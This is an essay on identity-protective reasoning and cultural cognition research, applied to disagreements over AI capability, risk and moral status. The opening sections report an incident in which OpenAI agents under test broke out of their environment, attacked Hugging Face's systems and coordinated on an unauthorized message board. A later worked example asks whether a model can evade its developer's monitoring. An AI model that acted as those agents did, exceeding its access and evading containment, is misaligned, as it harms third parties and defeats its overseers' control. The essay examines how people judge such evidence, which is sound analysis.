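# Identity-Protective Reasoning in Expert and Public Judgments about AI Minds and Risk

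## What identity-protective reasoning is, and how it could be recognized in views of AI

Identity-protective reasoning is people's tendency to judge evidence by whether its conclusion suits a group they belong to. Psychologists usually call it identity-protective cognition. They have used it mainly to explain why Americans with different politics disagree about matters of fact, such as whether humans are warming the climate or whether concealed handguns raise the murder rate. Disputes about artificial intelligence (AI) look similar. People disagree about how capable AI systems are, how dangerous they may become, and whether any has a mind that matters morally. People on each side often attribute the other side's view to loyalty or self-interest.

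An incident in July 2026 shows how hard such a diagnosis is to make. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and about 1,200 traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. The figures came from an outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI released its own technical report alongside theirs.

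Two people then read OpenAI's report and gave opposite accounts of the incident. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes three secret AI civilizations, the last of which took over part of OpenAI. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) attributes the incident to a failure of operational security. OpenAI had put agents trained to find vulnerabilities into an isolated environment, but had left inside it a shared component with network access that every agent could reach. Horatau, a security engineer, presented this as how the story would read to "any security engineer". Others responded much as their past views would suggest. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of inflated claims about AI, criticized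 Patel's account in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026). He endorsed the neuroscientist Anil Seth's complaint that Patel had credited lines of code with feelings and deaths, and so encouraged calls for AI rights.

Each of these readings fits the views of its author's peers. Loyalty to those peers may have shaped the readings, but a security engineer may also know more about isolated environments than a podcaster does.

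### What the terms mean

Much of the work defining identity-protective reasoning comes from Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, describes motivated reasoning as unconsciously fitting one's assessment of facts to a goal other than accuracy, such as thinking well of oneself or excusing conduct that serves one's interests. Reasoning is identity-protective when the goal is to keep one's standing in a group united by shared values. The group need not be a political party. Kahan notes in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm (PMRP)* that few people define themselves by ideology. Researchers use party or cultural outlook as a stand-in for the closer ties that matter to people.

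Kahan makes the definition precise with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more consistent the evidence is with a hypothesis than with the alternative. Suppose a reader puts the odds at 1 to 2 that AI agents will someday evade their makers' control on a large scale, and judges an incident report to be three times more consistent with that hypothesis than with its denial. Her odds should move to 3 to 2. Bayes' theorem does not specify how to arrive at this ratio. A truth-seeking reader bases it on the quality of the report, a reader with confirmation bias on what she already believes, and an identity-protective reader on how accepting the report would affect her place in the group.

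Confirmation bias and identity protection usually look alike from outside, because a person's group has helped form the beliefs she already holds. They are easier to distinguish on new subjects. A person with no opinion about a technology has no belief to confirm, but if her group already has strong feelings about business, regulation or technology in general, identity protection should make her lean the same way from the start. AI was a new subject for much of the public until recently, so it is a useful test case.

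Kahan also argues that this way of reasoning can be rational for the individual. One citizen's belief about climate change has no effect on the climate, but a belief that offends her friends and colleagues can damage her relationships with them. The same is true of most people's opinions about AI. The argument applies less well to an engineer deciding whether a model is safe to release, because the engineer's mistakes have consequences, though other people may bear most of them. Kahan expects the effect only when a position on a factual question has become a recognized sign of group membership. Climate change met that condition in the United States long ago, but whether any belief about AI meets it still has to be shown.

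### From cultural theory to cultural cognition

Before Kahan, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that groups select which dangers to worry about. The book dealt largely with American conflicts over pollution and nuclear power. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan reduces their theory to two claims. The first is that beliefs about danger help hold a way of life together, because a group can blame its deviants for putting the innocent at risk. The second is that people tend to adopt the beliefs about danger that support the way of life they are committed to.

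Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on one another rather than fend for themselves. "Grid" is how much rank, sex, descent or office determines what a person may do. The theory predicts that individualists will dismiss environmental warnings because accepting them would invite restrictions on commerce. Hierarchists will also dismiss them, because they take the warnings as an accusation that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians with a strong sense of solidarity will find the warnings easy to believe because they already regard industry as a source of injustice.

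Wildavsky's student Karl Dake tried to measure these outlooks with a separate scale for each, and ran into the problem that one respondent could score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. The theory then predicts nothing definite about that person. Kahan and his collaborators replaced Dake's scales with two continuous axes, so that every respondent occupies a single point on a map. Respondents say how far they agree with statements such as these:

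| Axis | Sample item at one end | Sample item at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy–egalitarianism | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." | "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal." |
| Individualism–communitarianism | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." | "It’s society’s responsibility to make sure everyone’s basic needs are met." |

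The full questionnaire has 30 items, and a short form has six for each axis. Kahan calls the resulting theory cultural cognition. It differs from Douglas and Wildavsky's theory in how it explains why people believe what suits their way of life. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that these beliefs exist because they sustain the way of life, which critics found mysterious because it seemed to treat a culture as having purposes. Kahan looks for the cause in individuals' ordinary psychological processes.

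The scales are limited as a tool for studying views of a technology used worldwide. Kahan's team developed them on Americans, and Douglas objected that they had an American feel. Kahan suspects they would perform poorly in translation, and sees no reason why a Swede should interpret a statement about welfare cheats as an American would.

The theory also makes no single clear prediction about AI. It predicts that individualists will resist alarm about a commercial product. Hierarchists are inclined to defer to established leaders, but those leaders disagree. Some of the loudest calls for a slowdown have come from the heads of AI companies, while other leaders offer reassurance. Kahan holds that the theory need not predict what groups will fight over, because which risks take on a cultural meaning depends on history. That is reasonable, but without separate evidence of the psychological process,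 the theory can fit almost any pattern after the fact.

### Capability, risk and moral status

Some kinds of questions leave more room for identity protection than others. Claims about what AI systems can do are largely checkable. For example, investigators can use server logs to determine whether agents got into Hugging Face's servers. But people can still disagree about how to describe what happened. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) objects to calling the episode "hacking" at all, arguing that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents.

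Claims about risk are partly forecasts, which nobody can check until their date arrives. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into premises of fact, forecast, cause, definition and value, then compared optimists with pessimists. On whether AI threatens human existence, beliefs about causes made up 40% of the root disagreements, forecasts 26%, current facts 19% and values 11%. The speakers mostly agreed that extinction would be bad but disagreed about how the technology will develop. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers said what they did, and someone protecting an identity could argue entirely in forecasts.

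Moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count for its own sake, is partly a question of value. Whether a system feels anything is a question of fact, though there is no agreed test for it. But no experiment can decide whether moral standing depends on feeling, life, or membership in a community. The closest case in the podcast study concerned AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who builds them, said that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest the measurements, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner counts as the benefit she claimed. Definitions and values appeared to play a larger part in the companionship debate as a whole, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

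Identity-protective reasoning is a way of handling evidence, so disagreement alone does not show that it is present. Two people who agree on every fact about a machine but differ over what deserves moral concern may both be reasoning without bias.

### Other reasons for a gap between groups

Different values alone can lead people to report different levels of worry about AI. Two people might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in twenty, but only one might think the benefits are worth the risk. Their answers to a poll about how worried they are would then differ, even though they agree on the odds.

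The obvious alternative to identity-protective reasoning in the case of Patel and Horatau is that they have different information. Security engineers have decades of experience with software escaping its confinement, so they may find an escape less remarkable. People who follow AI research closely may notice things about the agents' coordination that an engineer overlooks.

Trust is harder to separate from identity. Higgins blames the alarm over Hugging Face on a willingness to accept the industry's stories about the power of its own products. Anyone who shares that suspicion will discount OpenAI's report, and may be right to. But whom people trust can also depend on their identity. In an experiment that Kahan describes, members of the public read about a highly credentialed scientist. Half learned that he considered a risk such as global warming to be high, and half that he considered it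 low. They were more likely to call him an expert when he agreed with their cultural group. A researcher who treats trust only as a rival explanation may therefore remove part of the effect they are studying.

Material interests also divide people over AI. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) measured perceived benefit separately from cultural values in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, partly because popular accounts of AI often feature clear losers, such as workers whose jobs it takes. A truck driver may dislike self-driving trucks because they threaten his job, whatever his cultural worldview. Interests can also bias how a person reads evidence. That is motivated reasoning, but it protects a livelihood, so a remedy aimed at group identity would not address it.

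### Five signs, and why none is conclusive

Kahan warned in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that claims of motivated reasoning easily become circular. The claim is that a person believes something because it is useful to her, and the evidence is that believing it would be useful. Avoiding this circularity requires observable evidence. Five findings would count in favor of identity protection.

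1. Groups differ on questions of fact. A difference in values alone should not affect answers about what a system did in a test. The sign is stronger when unrelated facts cluster, as when opinion on handguns predicts opinion on the climate. But groups also read different news and trust different sources, and either could produce the same cluster. With AI there is sometimes no party gap to explain. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of Americans hold that view and that worry about AI crosses party lines. The relevant groups may not be parties at all: McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of factions where many people imagine two sides.

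2. The gap widens with reasoning skill. If ignorance caused the disagreement, the ablest reasoners should come closest together. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, found that the people who scored highest on a test of reflective thinking were the most likely to reason in line with their ideology. Kahan's *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* cites the same pattern for climate change and gun control. (Science curiosity, the disposition to seek out scientific information for pleasure, may work differently.) Yet skilled reasoners may also have read more of what their own side writes, and Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, question whether motivation is what produces the effect among the highly numerate.

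3. People judge the same data differently when the conclusion changes. Kahan regards this as the proper test. In one experiment he and his colleagues showed everyone the same film of a protest, and told some viewers that the protesters opposed abortion and others that they supported gay rights. Whether viewers saw the protesters block and scream at passersby depended on whether the cause suited their own outlook. The equivalent for AI would be a safety study with identical methods and a reassuring or an alarming result. Giving each side a different piece of unwelcome evidence will not do, since one piece may simply be weaker. Even the proper test leaves an opening, because a reader with good grounds for one conclusion may reasonably suspect a study that reports the other.

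4. Opinion moves after a party cue, a signal of where a party or its leaders stand. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes how Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus set up such an experiment in 2013. They varied whether the arguments on each side were strong or weak, and also whether readers saw no party positions, party positions that were not polarized, or polarized ones. The design can show whether a cue makes people less sensitive to the quality of an argument. But a cue is also information. A voter without time to study AI policy may sensibly rely on politicians who share her aims, much as a patient relies on a doctor.

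5. Opinion moves when a researcher makes an identity salient, for instance by asking people about their party or profession before asking about AI. They learn nothing new about the technology, so a difference in information is a poor explanation of any shift. The reminder may still hint at the answer that the group, or the researcher, expects, and people may change what they say without changing what they think. The absence of a shift proves little too, because someone who always sees AI through her profession needs no reminder of it.

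Several signs together would be much stronger evidence than any one, particularly if they came from the same people answering the same factual question.

### A motive does not settle the truth

A group's view of AI could be correct even if the evidence showed that the group holds it out of loyalty. Both sides of the dispute over AI regulation have lately argued as though motive settled the matter. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) recounts that critics call the warnings about AI a paid influence campaign, and replies that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the critics. Even if both accusations are accurate, we know no more about whether developers can control the systems they are building.

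A person's motive does affect how much weight her opinion deserves as testimony. If she would have said the same thing whatever the facts were, her saying it has a likelihood ratio of one, and listeners should become neither more nor less confident in her conclusion. Her arguments and data still need checking like anyone else's. Accusing her of bias is also unlikely to persuade her. The Cultural Cognition Project cautions that explaining identity-protective reasoning to an audience can trigger the defensiveness it describes.

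## The experiments behind the theory, and why they are disputed

Three studies by Kahan and his collaborators did the most to make identity-protective reasoning a standard explanation for public disputes about science. The last, on how people read a small table of numbers, became the most famous, but other researchers have often failed to reproduce its main result.

### Whom people count as an expert

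Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman published the experiment on trust in scientists in 2011, in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*. They showed 1,500 American adults the credentials of fictional authors who wrote about climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns. Each author had a doctorate and a professorship from leading universities. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an excerpt in which the author called the risk either high or low. Participants then said whether they considered the author a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

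When the climate author warned of danger, people with hierarchical and individualist values were more than 70 percentage points less likely to accept him as an expert than people with egalitarian and communitarian values. When he called the evidence unsettled, the egalitarian communitarians were less likely to accept him, by more than 50 points. The gaps were also large for handguns but smaller for nuclear waste.

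Kahan and his coauthors used this to explain why appeals to scientific consensus so often fail. If the scientists people regard as experts are mostly those who agree with them, each side can sincerely believe that the experts support it. The Cultural Cognition Project states the general claim as "culture is prior to fact," meaning that people learn from their group what counts as valid evidence, so they may not recognize a scientific question as settled when the answer conflicts with the group's values.

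### Science literacy and climate change

A popular rival explanation was that the public knows too little science. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (2012) by surveying 1,540 American adults. Respondents rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10 and answered questions on basic science and numeracy (the ability and inclination to reason with numbers).

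Concern fell very slightly as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. If ignorance explained the lack of alarm, concern should have risen. The overall correlations combined opposite trends in the two cultural groups. Higher scores went with somewhat more worry among egalitarian communitarians and with less worry among hierarchical individualists. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's summary, the people with the most scientific knowledge and skill were "the ones among whom cultural polarization was greatest".

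A survey like this cannot show that skill caused the gap, because people who know more science differ from others in many ways. Climate change may also be an unusual subject. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook examined a wide range of contentious scientific issues and found very little partisan disagreement. Better reasoners were generally more likely to hold pro-science beliefs. Kahan would accept part of this, since he thinks few factual questions become markers of group membership. But he predicts that on those few questions, better reasoners on opposing sides will disagree more than weaker reasoners do. Showing that this happens because of how they handle evidence required an experiment.

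### The skin-cream problem

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, ran that experiment on 1,111 American adults. Some read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes and saw the four counts in the first two columns below. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who did not.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share who got better |
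|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

The correct method is to compare rates. Among patients who used the cream, 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 74.8% got better. Among those who didn't, 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 83.6% got better, so patients who used the cream did worse.

Most people take one of two shortcuts. They compare 223 with 75 and notice that most users improved, or they compare 223 with 107 and notice that more users than non-users improved. Both shortcuts suggest that the cream works, but the researchers had chosen the numbers so that this answer would be wrong.

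They then reused the numbers with different labels. In some versions they swapped the two column headings, which reversed the correct answer. In others, the rows became cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns, and the columns counted cities where crime fell or rose.

| Heading above 223 and 107 | Answer the shortcuts suggest | Correct answer | Whom the correct answer suits |
|---|---|---|---|
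| Rash got better | Cream helps | Cream harms | Neither side |
| Rash got worse | Cream harms | Cream helps | Neither side |
| Crime decreased | Ban reduces crime | Ban increases crime | Conservative Republicans |
| Crime increased | Ban increases crime | Ban reduces crime | Liberal Democrats |

The problem was hard in every version, and 59% of participants got it wrong. In the skin-cream version, more numerate participants did better, and political views made no meaningful difference. Among the most numerate tenth of participants, 75% answered the skin-cream version correctly, but only 57% answered the gun-ban version correctly.

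The researchers used a statistical model to find where the loss came from, comparing people who had answered seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly with people who had answered three. When the right answer suited their politics, the more numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely to find it than the less numerate ones, and the more numerate liberals were 32 points more likely. When the right answer went against their politics, the advantage was 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap in correct answers between people whose politics the data supported and people whose politics it contradicted therefore grew from 25 points at low numeracy to 45 at high numeracy.

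Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people stopped after a quick look at the table if they liked the answer it suggested, and did the harder calculation that revealed the mistake only if they disliked it. Simple party loyalty would not produce this pattern, because people who chose their party's answer without looking at the numbers would have done equally well at every level of numeracy whenever that answer was correct.

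The gap grew by an estimated 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true growth could have been very small. A participant of average politics and numeracy was also 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that the ban increased crime. The researchers had not predicted this, and suggested that many people on both sides already expected such a ban to fail. Critics soon asked whether prior beliefs could explain the other findings too.

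### What survived replication

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) cites ten independent attempts to find the numeracy effect. One succeeded, in an Australian sample. Six failed and three had mixed results.

A study may fail to find that numeracy increases polarization and still find that politics affects answers. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found motivated reasoning, but it was no stronger among more numerate participants. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) replaced gun control with migration policy and likewise found that highly numerate participants were no more polarized than others.

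For *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) registered their analysis in advance and recruited 3,000 participants. They found no general tendency for the effect of politics to grow with numeracy. Stagnaro and colleagues list the result as mixed, while Glüer-Pagin and Spectre list it among the studies that did not find the effect.

Kahan and Peters replied to the early failures to replicate in a 2017 paper, calling rumors of nonreplication greatly exaggerated. That October, a post on the Cultural Cognition Project's website raised the question of whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication. The defenders objected mainly to the samples. An effect that depends on both political outlook and numeracy is hard to detect without many participants at every combination of the two, which small convenience samples do not provide.

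Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to meet this complaint. They checked with one of the original authors that AmeriSpeak, a survey panel that recruits a random sample of Americans, would be representative enough. They then gave 2,355 people, about twice the original sample, a table on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. The tables used the same counts as the original study.

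Participants were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their politics. More numerate participants also did better, but by almost the same amount whether the result was welcome or not. The model's coefficient for numeracy was 0.111 for welcome results and 0.110 for unwelcome ones. On gun control, politics even had a larger effect on less numerate participants, at 19 points for those below the median in numeracy and 2 points for those above it. But only about 470 people saw the gun-control version, and this reversal was not statistically significant.

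Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, also failed to find the numeracy effect when they sorted 1,000 American adults by political identity. Their study is weaker evidence, partly because they recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and registered their plan after analyzing part of the data. In two of the four versions, one of them about skin cream, more numerate participants did worse than less numerate ones. Numeracy had helped with both skin-cream versions in the original study, so Yu and Opfer's participants may have approached the task differently.

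Political outlook correlated only weakly (0.24) with participants' views on gun control. In an unplanned analysis, Yu and Opfer sorted people by the opinion they had given beforehand instead of by politics, and the numeracy effect appeared. Perhaps numerate people defend their own beliefs more than their party's. But *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) reports that numeracy did not strengthen the tendency to err in the direction of one's attitude, and that more numerate people made smaller errors overall.

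The effect of politics on answers has held up reasonably well, but the finding that it grows with numeracy has not. The effect may also be smaller than the original study suggested, although the figures are not directly comparable, because 9.3 points is an average over all participants and the original 25 and 45 points compared people with fairly strong political leanings. One of the five signs of identity protection, a gap that widens with reasoning skill, has therefore lost its best experimental support. The skin-cream experiment is not reliable evidence that the cleverest people on the other side of a dispute about AI are the most biased.

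### How unbiased readers can diverge

Even if the effect of politics is reliable, its cause is uncertain. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have argued that such results may reflect people's prior beliefs about the facts rather than their loyalties. James Druckman and Mary McGrath have raised a similar objection to research on climate opinion. They argue that people who trust different sources can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, even if they all want only to be accurate.

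Bayes' theorem shows how. Suppose Anna and Ben both think it 50% likely that an AI model can evade its developer's monitoring, and a research institute then reports that the model can. Anna thinks the institute is careful, but Ben thinks the institute depends on donors who expect alarming results and might well have published the same finding whether or not it was true.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
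| Chance of this report if the model can evade monitoring | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of this report if it cannot | 10% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 1.2 |
| Odds after the report (starting from 1 to 1) | 9 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Belief after the report | 90% | 55% |

Anna and Ben began in agreement, read the same report and made no reasoning errors, yet ended 35 percentage points apart. More evidence of the same kind would bring their estimates together only slowly. After ten independent reports, Anna would be practically certain and Ben would be at 86%. If Ben suspected that the same donors were behind all ten, the last nine would hardly change his estimate.

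Distrust can even make a message raise belief in the claim it denies. Suppose the developer denies that its model can evade monitoring. Carla, who also started at 50%, thinks companies issue such denials 60% of the time when they have something to hide and 30% of the time when they do not. The denial should raise her belief that the model can evade monitoring to 67%.

The same reasoning applies to the 2011 experiment. Consider a reader who is 95% sure that humans are warming the climate. She believes that good scientists get such questions right 90% of the time and weak ones 50% of the time, and that a professor with impressive credentials has an 80% chance of being good. She should raise that last figure to 87% if he agrees with her about the climate and lower it to 53% if he disagrees. Given her beliefs, she is right to judge his expertise by his conclusion, as Kahan's participants did.

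Prior beliefs can also reasonably affect how someone reads a table, though the reason is less obvious. Participants were asked what the study showed, and a person's opinion of gun control has no bearing on whether 74.8% is less than 83.6%. But people know that they misread tables, and they can use their beliefs to decide when to check. Suppose a reader thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that handgun bans reduce crime, expects a study to find whatever is true, and knows that her first impression of a table is right 70% of the time. If the table first seems to show that the ban reduced crime, she can be about 95% confident in that reading and may sensibly stop. If it first seems to show that the ban increased crime, the chance that she is right is only 21%, so she should look again. A numerate reader who looks again will find any error. This produces the selective effort that Kahan and colleagues described,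 even if the reader has no wish to please a group.

### The defenders' reply

The AmeriSpeak study gives the defenders some support. Stagnaro and colleagues asked participants for their views before the task, and people were about 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the data agreed with those views. Controlling for these prior views reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Tappin and Rand, who had helped develop the objection from prior beliefs, thus found an effect of politics that stated beliefs did not explain. The test is not decisive, because a survey question measures a belief only roughly, and political identity may reflect the part of the belief that the question missed.

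Kahan's theory also allows a more basic reply. If culture is prior to fact, people get their prior beliefs and their trust in sources partly from their group. Ben may distrust the institute because everyone he works with makes fun of it. He could then calculate correctly from his starting assumptions and still reach a conclusion shaped by his group loyalties.

If, as this reply claims, identity has its effect before anyone reads the evidence, experiments on how people read evidence cannot confirm the theory. Its defenders would need to show that Ben's distrust comes from loyalty rather than experience. His colleagues may make fun of the institute because they have caught it exaggerating, in which case he has learned something useful from them.

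### Designs that could separate the accounts

One approach is to ask people how reliable they think a source is before they know what it found. If Ben thinks the institute would report evasion 60% of the time when it is possible and 50% of the time when it is not, his figures justify only a small response to an alarming report. But a reassuring report should also lower his belief that evasion is possible only from 50% to 44%. If he dismisses the alarming report and then accepts a reassuring one from the same institute as proof that the model is safe, he contradicts his own stated view of the source. An experimenter could give different people opposite results and check whether such contradictions favor each person's group.

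Another approach is to use evidence so simple that its strength is not in dispute. Musolff and Yanay (2025), in *Politically Motivated Reasoning*, planned two estimation tasks of this general kind to track how far beliefs move in response to simple signals. In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler had already found a way to control for prior beliefs. He asked people political questions with numerical answers, and had them give a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A source that was either always right or always wrong then told them that the answer was higher or lower than their number. Since they considered both equally likely, the message gave them no information about whether the source was honest. They nevertheless rated the source as more likely to be honest when its message favored their party. Neither prior beliefs nor past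 experience of the source can easily explain this result.

Experiments also need to distinguish errors in arithmetic from motivated reasoning. Yu and Opfer drew the counts as shaded lines of equal length, which made the proportions visible, and accuracy rose from 43% to 56%. The lines helped as much with skin cream as with guns, so a good part of the difficulty was not political. Gustafsson (2025), in *Overcoming ideology consistent biases*, gave participants a problem about either Muslim prayer rooms and extremism or skin cream, then presented it again with an aid to solving it. If people still give the wrong answer that fits their views after the aid has made the right one easy to see, poor arithmetic is no longer a good explanation.

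None of these designs shows that people are motivated by keeping their standing in a group. They may simply enjoy good news about their party. To find out, researchers would have to vary the motive itself. A conference talk, SIPS's *Motivated Reasoning* (2025), described a plan to do this after first repeating an earlier study, and to check beforehand that the manipulation worked. To test identity protection, an experimenter could tell some participants that members of their own group would see their answers and promise others privacy. If people are protecting their standing, an audience should make them more biased. But the audience might change only what some participants say, not what they believe, so the experimenter would also have to ask them again later, in private.

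## Science curiosity and the gap between groups

Science curiosity is the best-known trait that might bring opposing groups together if knowing more science does not. In a 2017 paper, "Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing", Dan Kahan, Asheley Landrum, Katie Carpenter, Laura Helft and Kathleen Hall Jamieson reported that science-curious people on the left and right were less divided than other people, and more willing to read news that went against their side. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of opinions about AI.

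### How the scale works

The research began when Kahan's group at Yale and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania worked with a documentary studio that wanted to know who enjoys science films. The Cultural Cognition Project defined science curiosity as a lasting disposition to seek out scientific information for pleasure, as opposed to a passing interest sparked by a good headline.

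Asking people directly is a poor way to measure science curiosity. About four in five Americans say they are interested in new scientific discoveries, but some may say so because it sounds good. In *Measuring Interest in Science*, Landrum, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) tried to avoid this problem by presenting their questionnaire as a marketing survey. They scattered the science questions among others about sports, religion, celebrities and business, so that participants had no reason to think the survey was about science.

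They also measured behavior. Participants reported whether they had read a book about scientific research or gone to a science lecture in the past year. Partway through the study, they chose one of four sets of news stories (science, entertainment, sports or finance), then had to read a story from that set and answer questions about it. Choosing science therefore took more commitment than claiming to be interested in it. People who had claimed more interest in science were more likely to choose the science stories, which suggested that their claims were at least partly sincere.

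The researchers then combined the answers using item response theory, a statistical method that allows for some answers being stronger signs of a trait than others. For a yes-or-no question, the model is:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is a person's curiosity in standard deviations from the average, b is the level of curiosity at which a person is equally likely to answer yes or no, and a is how sharply the question separates curious people from others. Suppose a question asks whether someone has read a science book, and its b is 1 and its a is 1.5. A person of average curiosity has an 18% chance of answering yes, and a person two standard deviations above average has an 82% chance. A yes to this question should raise someone's score more than a yes to a question that nearly everyone answers the same way.

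To test the science curiosity scale, Landrum and colleagues showed 2,267 American adults a ten-minute documentary clip about the evolution of color vision, and let half of them turn it off early. People with high scores watched for longer, found the clip more interesting and more often asked for the full episode. Curiosity scores predicted this engagement better than a test of science comprehension did. Self-reported interest in science correlated with comprehension at only 0.26, which means that many people know a lot of science without seeking it out, and many enthusiasts know little.

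It is less clear that the scale reliably shows which groups are more curious. The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED used it in two surveys, reported in *Cracking the Code* (2019). In the first, 13% of millennials scored high, against 6% of other adults. The second, of 2,500 adults, did not find millennials substantially more curious than other generations. KQED thought differences in how the survey companies recruited people might explain part of the discrepancy.

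### What Kahan and his colleagues found

The first finding came from a survey of about 2,500 people. Kahan estimated how a typical liberal Democrat's and a typical conservative Republican's perceptions of various risks changed with science comprehension and with science curiosity, holding the other constant. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, as comprehension rose, their perceptions moved apart on subjects including climate change, fracking, gun possession and marijuana legalization, but as curiosity rose, they moved in the same direction. Greater curiosity went with more concern about some risks, less about others, and sometimes no difference. Landrum and Kahan (2018) report in *Effective Climate Communication* that more curious people were more likely to accept the evidence of human-caused warming, whatever their politics.

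Kahan believed that people use other traits that help them understand science to defend their group's position, and he had expected curiosity to work the same way. "No way did I expect to see this," he wrote. He tentatively suggested that curious people enjoy being surprised, so they come across more evidence against their own side.

He and his colleagues tested this in an experiment on what people choose to read. Each participant saw two headlines about climate science and picked the more interesting story. One headline supported concern about climate change and the other supported skepticism. The researchers also varied which of the two they presented as surprising:

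| Version | Headline presented as familiar | Headline presented as surprising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More evidence that warming slowed in the last decade (skeptical) | Arctic ice is melting faster than expected (concerned) |
| 2 | More evidence linking warming to extreme weather (concerned) | Ice is increasing in Antarctica and not raising sea levels (skeptical) |

Participants low in curiosity tended to choose the story that suited their politics. The Cultural Cognition Project reports that moderately curious people were 32 percentage points (±19) more likely than moderately incurious people to choose the story that went against their politics.

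According to the project's account, curious people on both sides preferred the surprising, unwelcome story. PBS's *Scientific curiosity could bridge partisan divide, new study says* gives less symmetrical figures. A conservative Republican of above-average curiosity had a 62% chance of choosing the story that supported concern about climate change. A moderately curious liberal Democrat had a 44% chance of choosing the skeptical story, so curious liberals were still somewhat more likely to pick the familiar one that agreed with them.

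It is also unclear how many people made this choice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Curiosity About Science Helps to Offset Political Biases* gives samples of 2,500 and 3,000 for the research overall, and Landrum and Kahan give 3,000 for the experiment. Kahan's Scientific American article, *Why Smart People Are Vulnerable to Putting Tribe Before Truth*, gives 750 for the headline choice. Perhaps only a quarter of the larger sample was given the choice, which would help explain the wide margin of error.

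### What the findings do not show

Two groups can move in the same direction without getting closer. Suppose incurious conservatives rate the risk of climate change at 40 out of 100 and incurious liberals rate it at 70. If curious members of both groups give ratings 10 points higher, they are still 30 points apart. Kahan and his colleagues did report that the gap shrank as curiosity rose, but this needs to be tested separately from whether both groups' ratings rose. A gap can also shrink because one group is already near the maximum. Nearly all liberals who know a lot of science already accept that humans are warming the climate, so curiosity could hardly raise that share further.

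Even if the gap does shrink as curiosity rises, that would show only that politics predicts beliefs less strongly among more curious people, which statisticians call moderation. It would not show that making people more curious weakens the effect of politics, because the researchers measured curiosity and did not assign it. Curious conservatives may differ from other conservatives in ways that matter more, such as having weaker ties to their party or more liberal friends.

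This distinction is often missing from popular accounts. KQED lists among its findings that science curiosity "can overcome political and cultural beliefs". In its first survey, 92% of highly curious millennials said they could separate their politics from their opinions on science, compared with 69% of the least curious. But people usually don't notice their own biased reasoning, so these assurances are weak evidence. The answers about religion are perhaps better evidence. 46% of the highly curious said their acceptance of scientific facts sometimes conflicted with their religious beliefs, compared with 26% of the least curious, and someone who dismissed every unwelcome fact would have little reason to report such a conflict.

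The headline experiment measured what people chose to read, and PBS notes that the results do not show whether anyone changed their mind afterwards. A person may read the other side's evidence to find fault with it.

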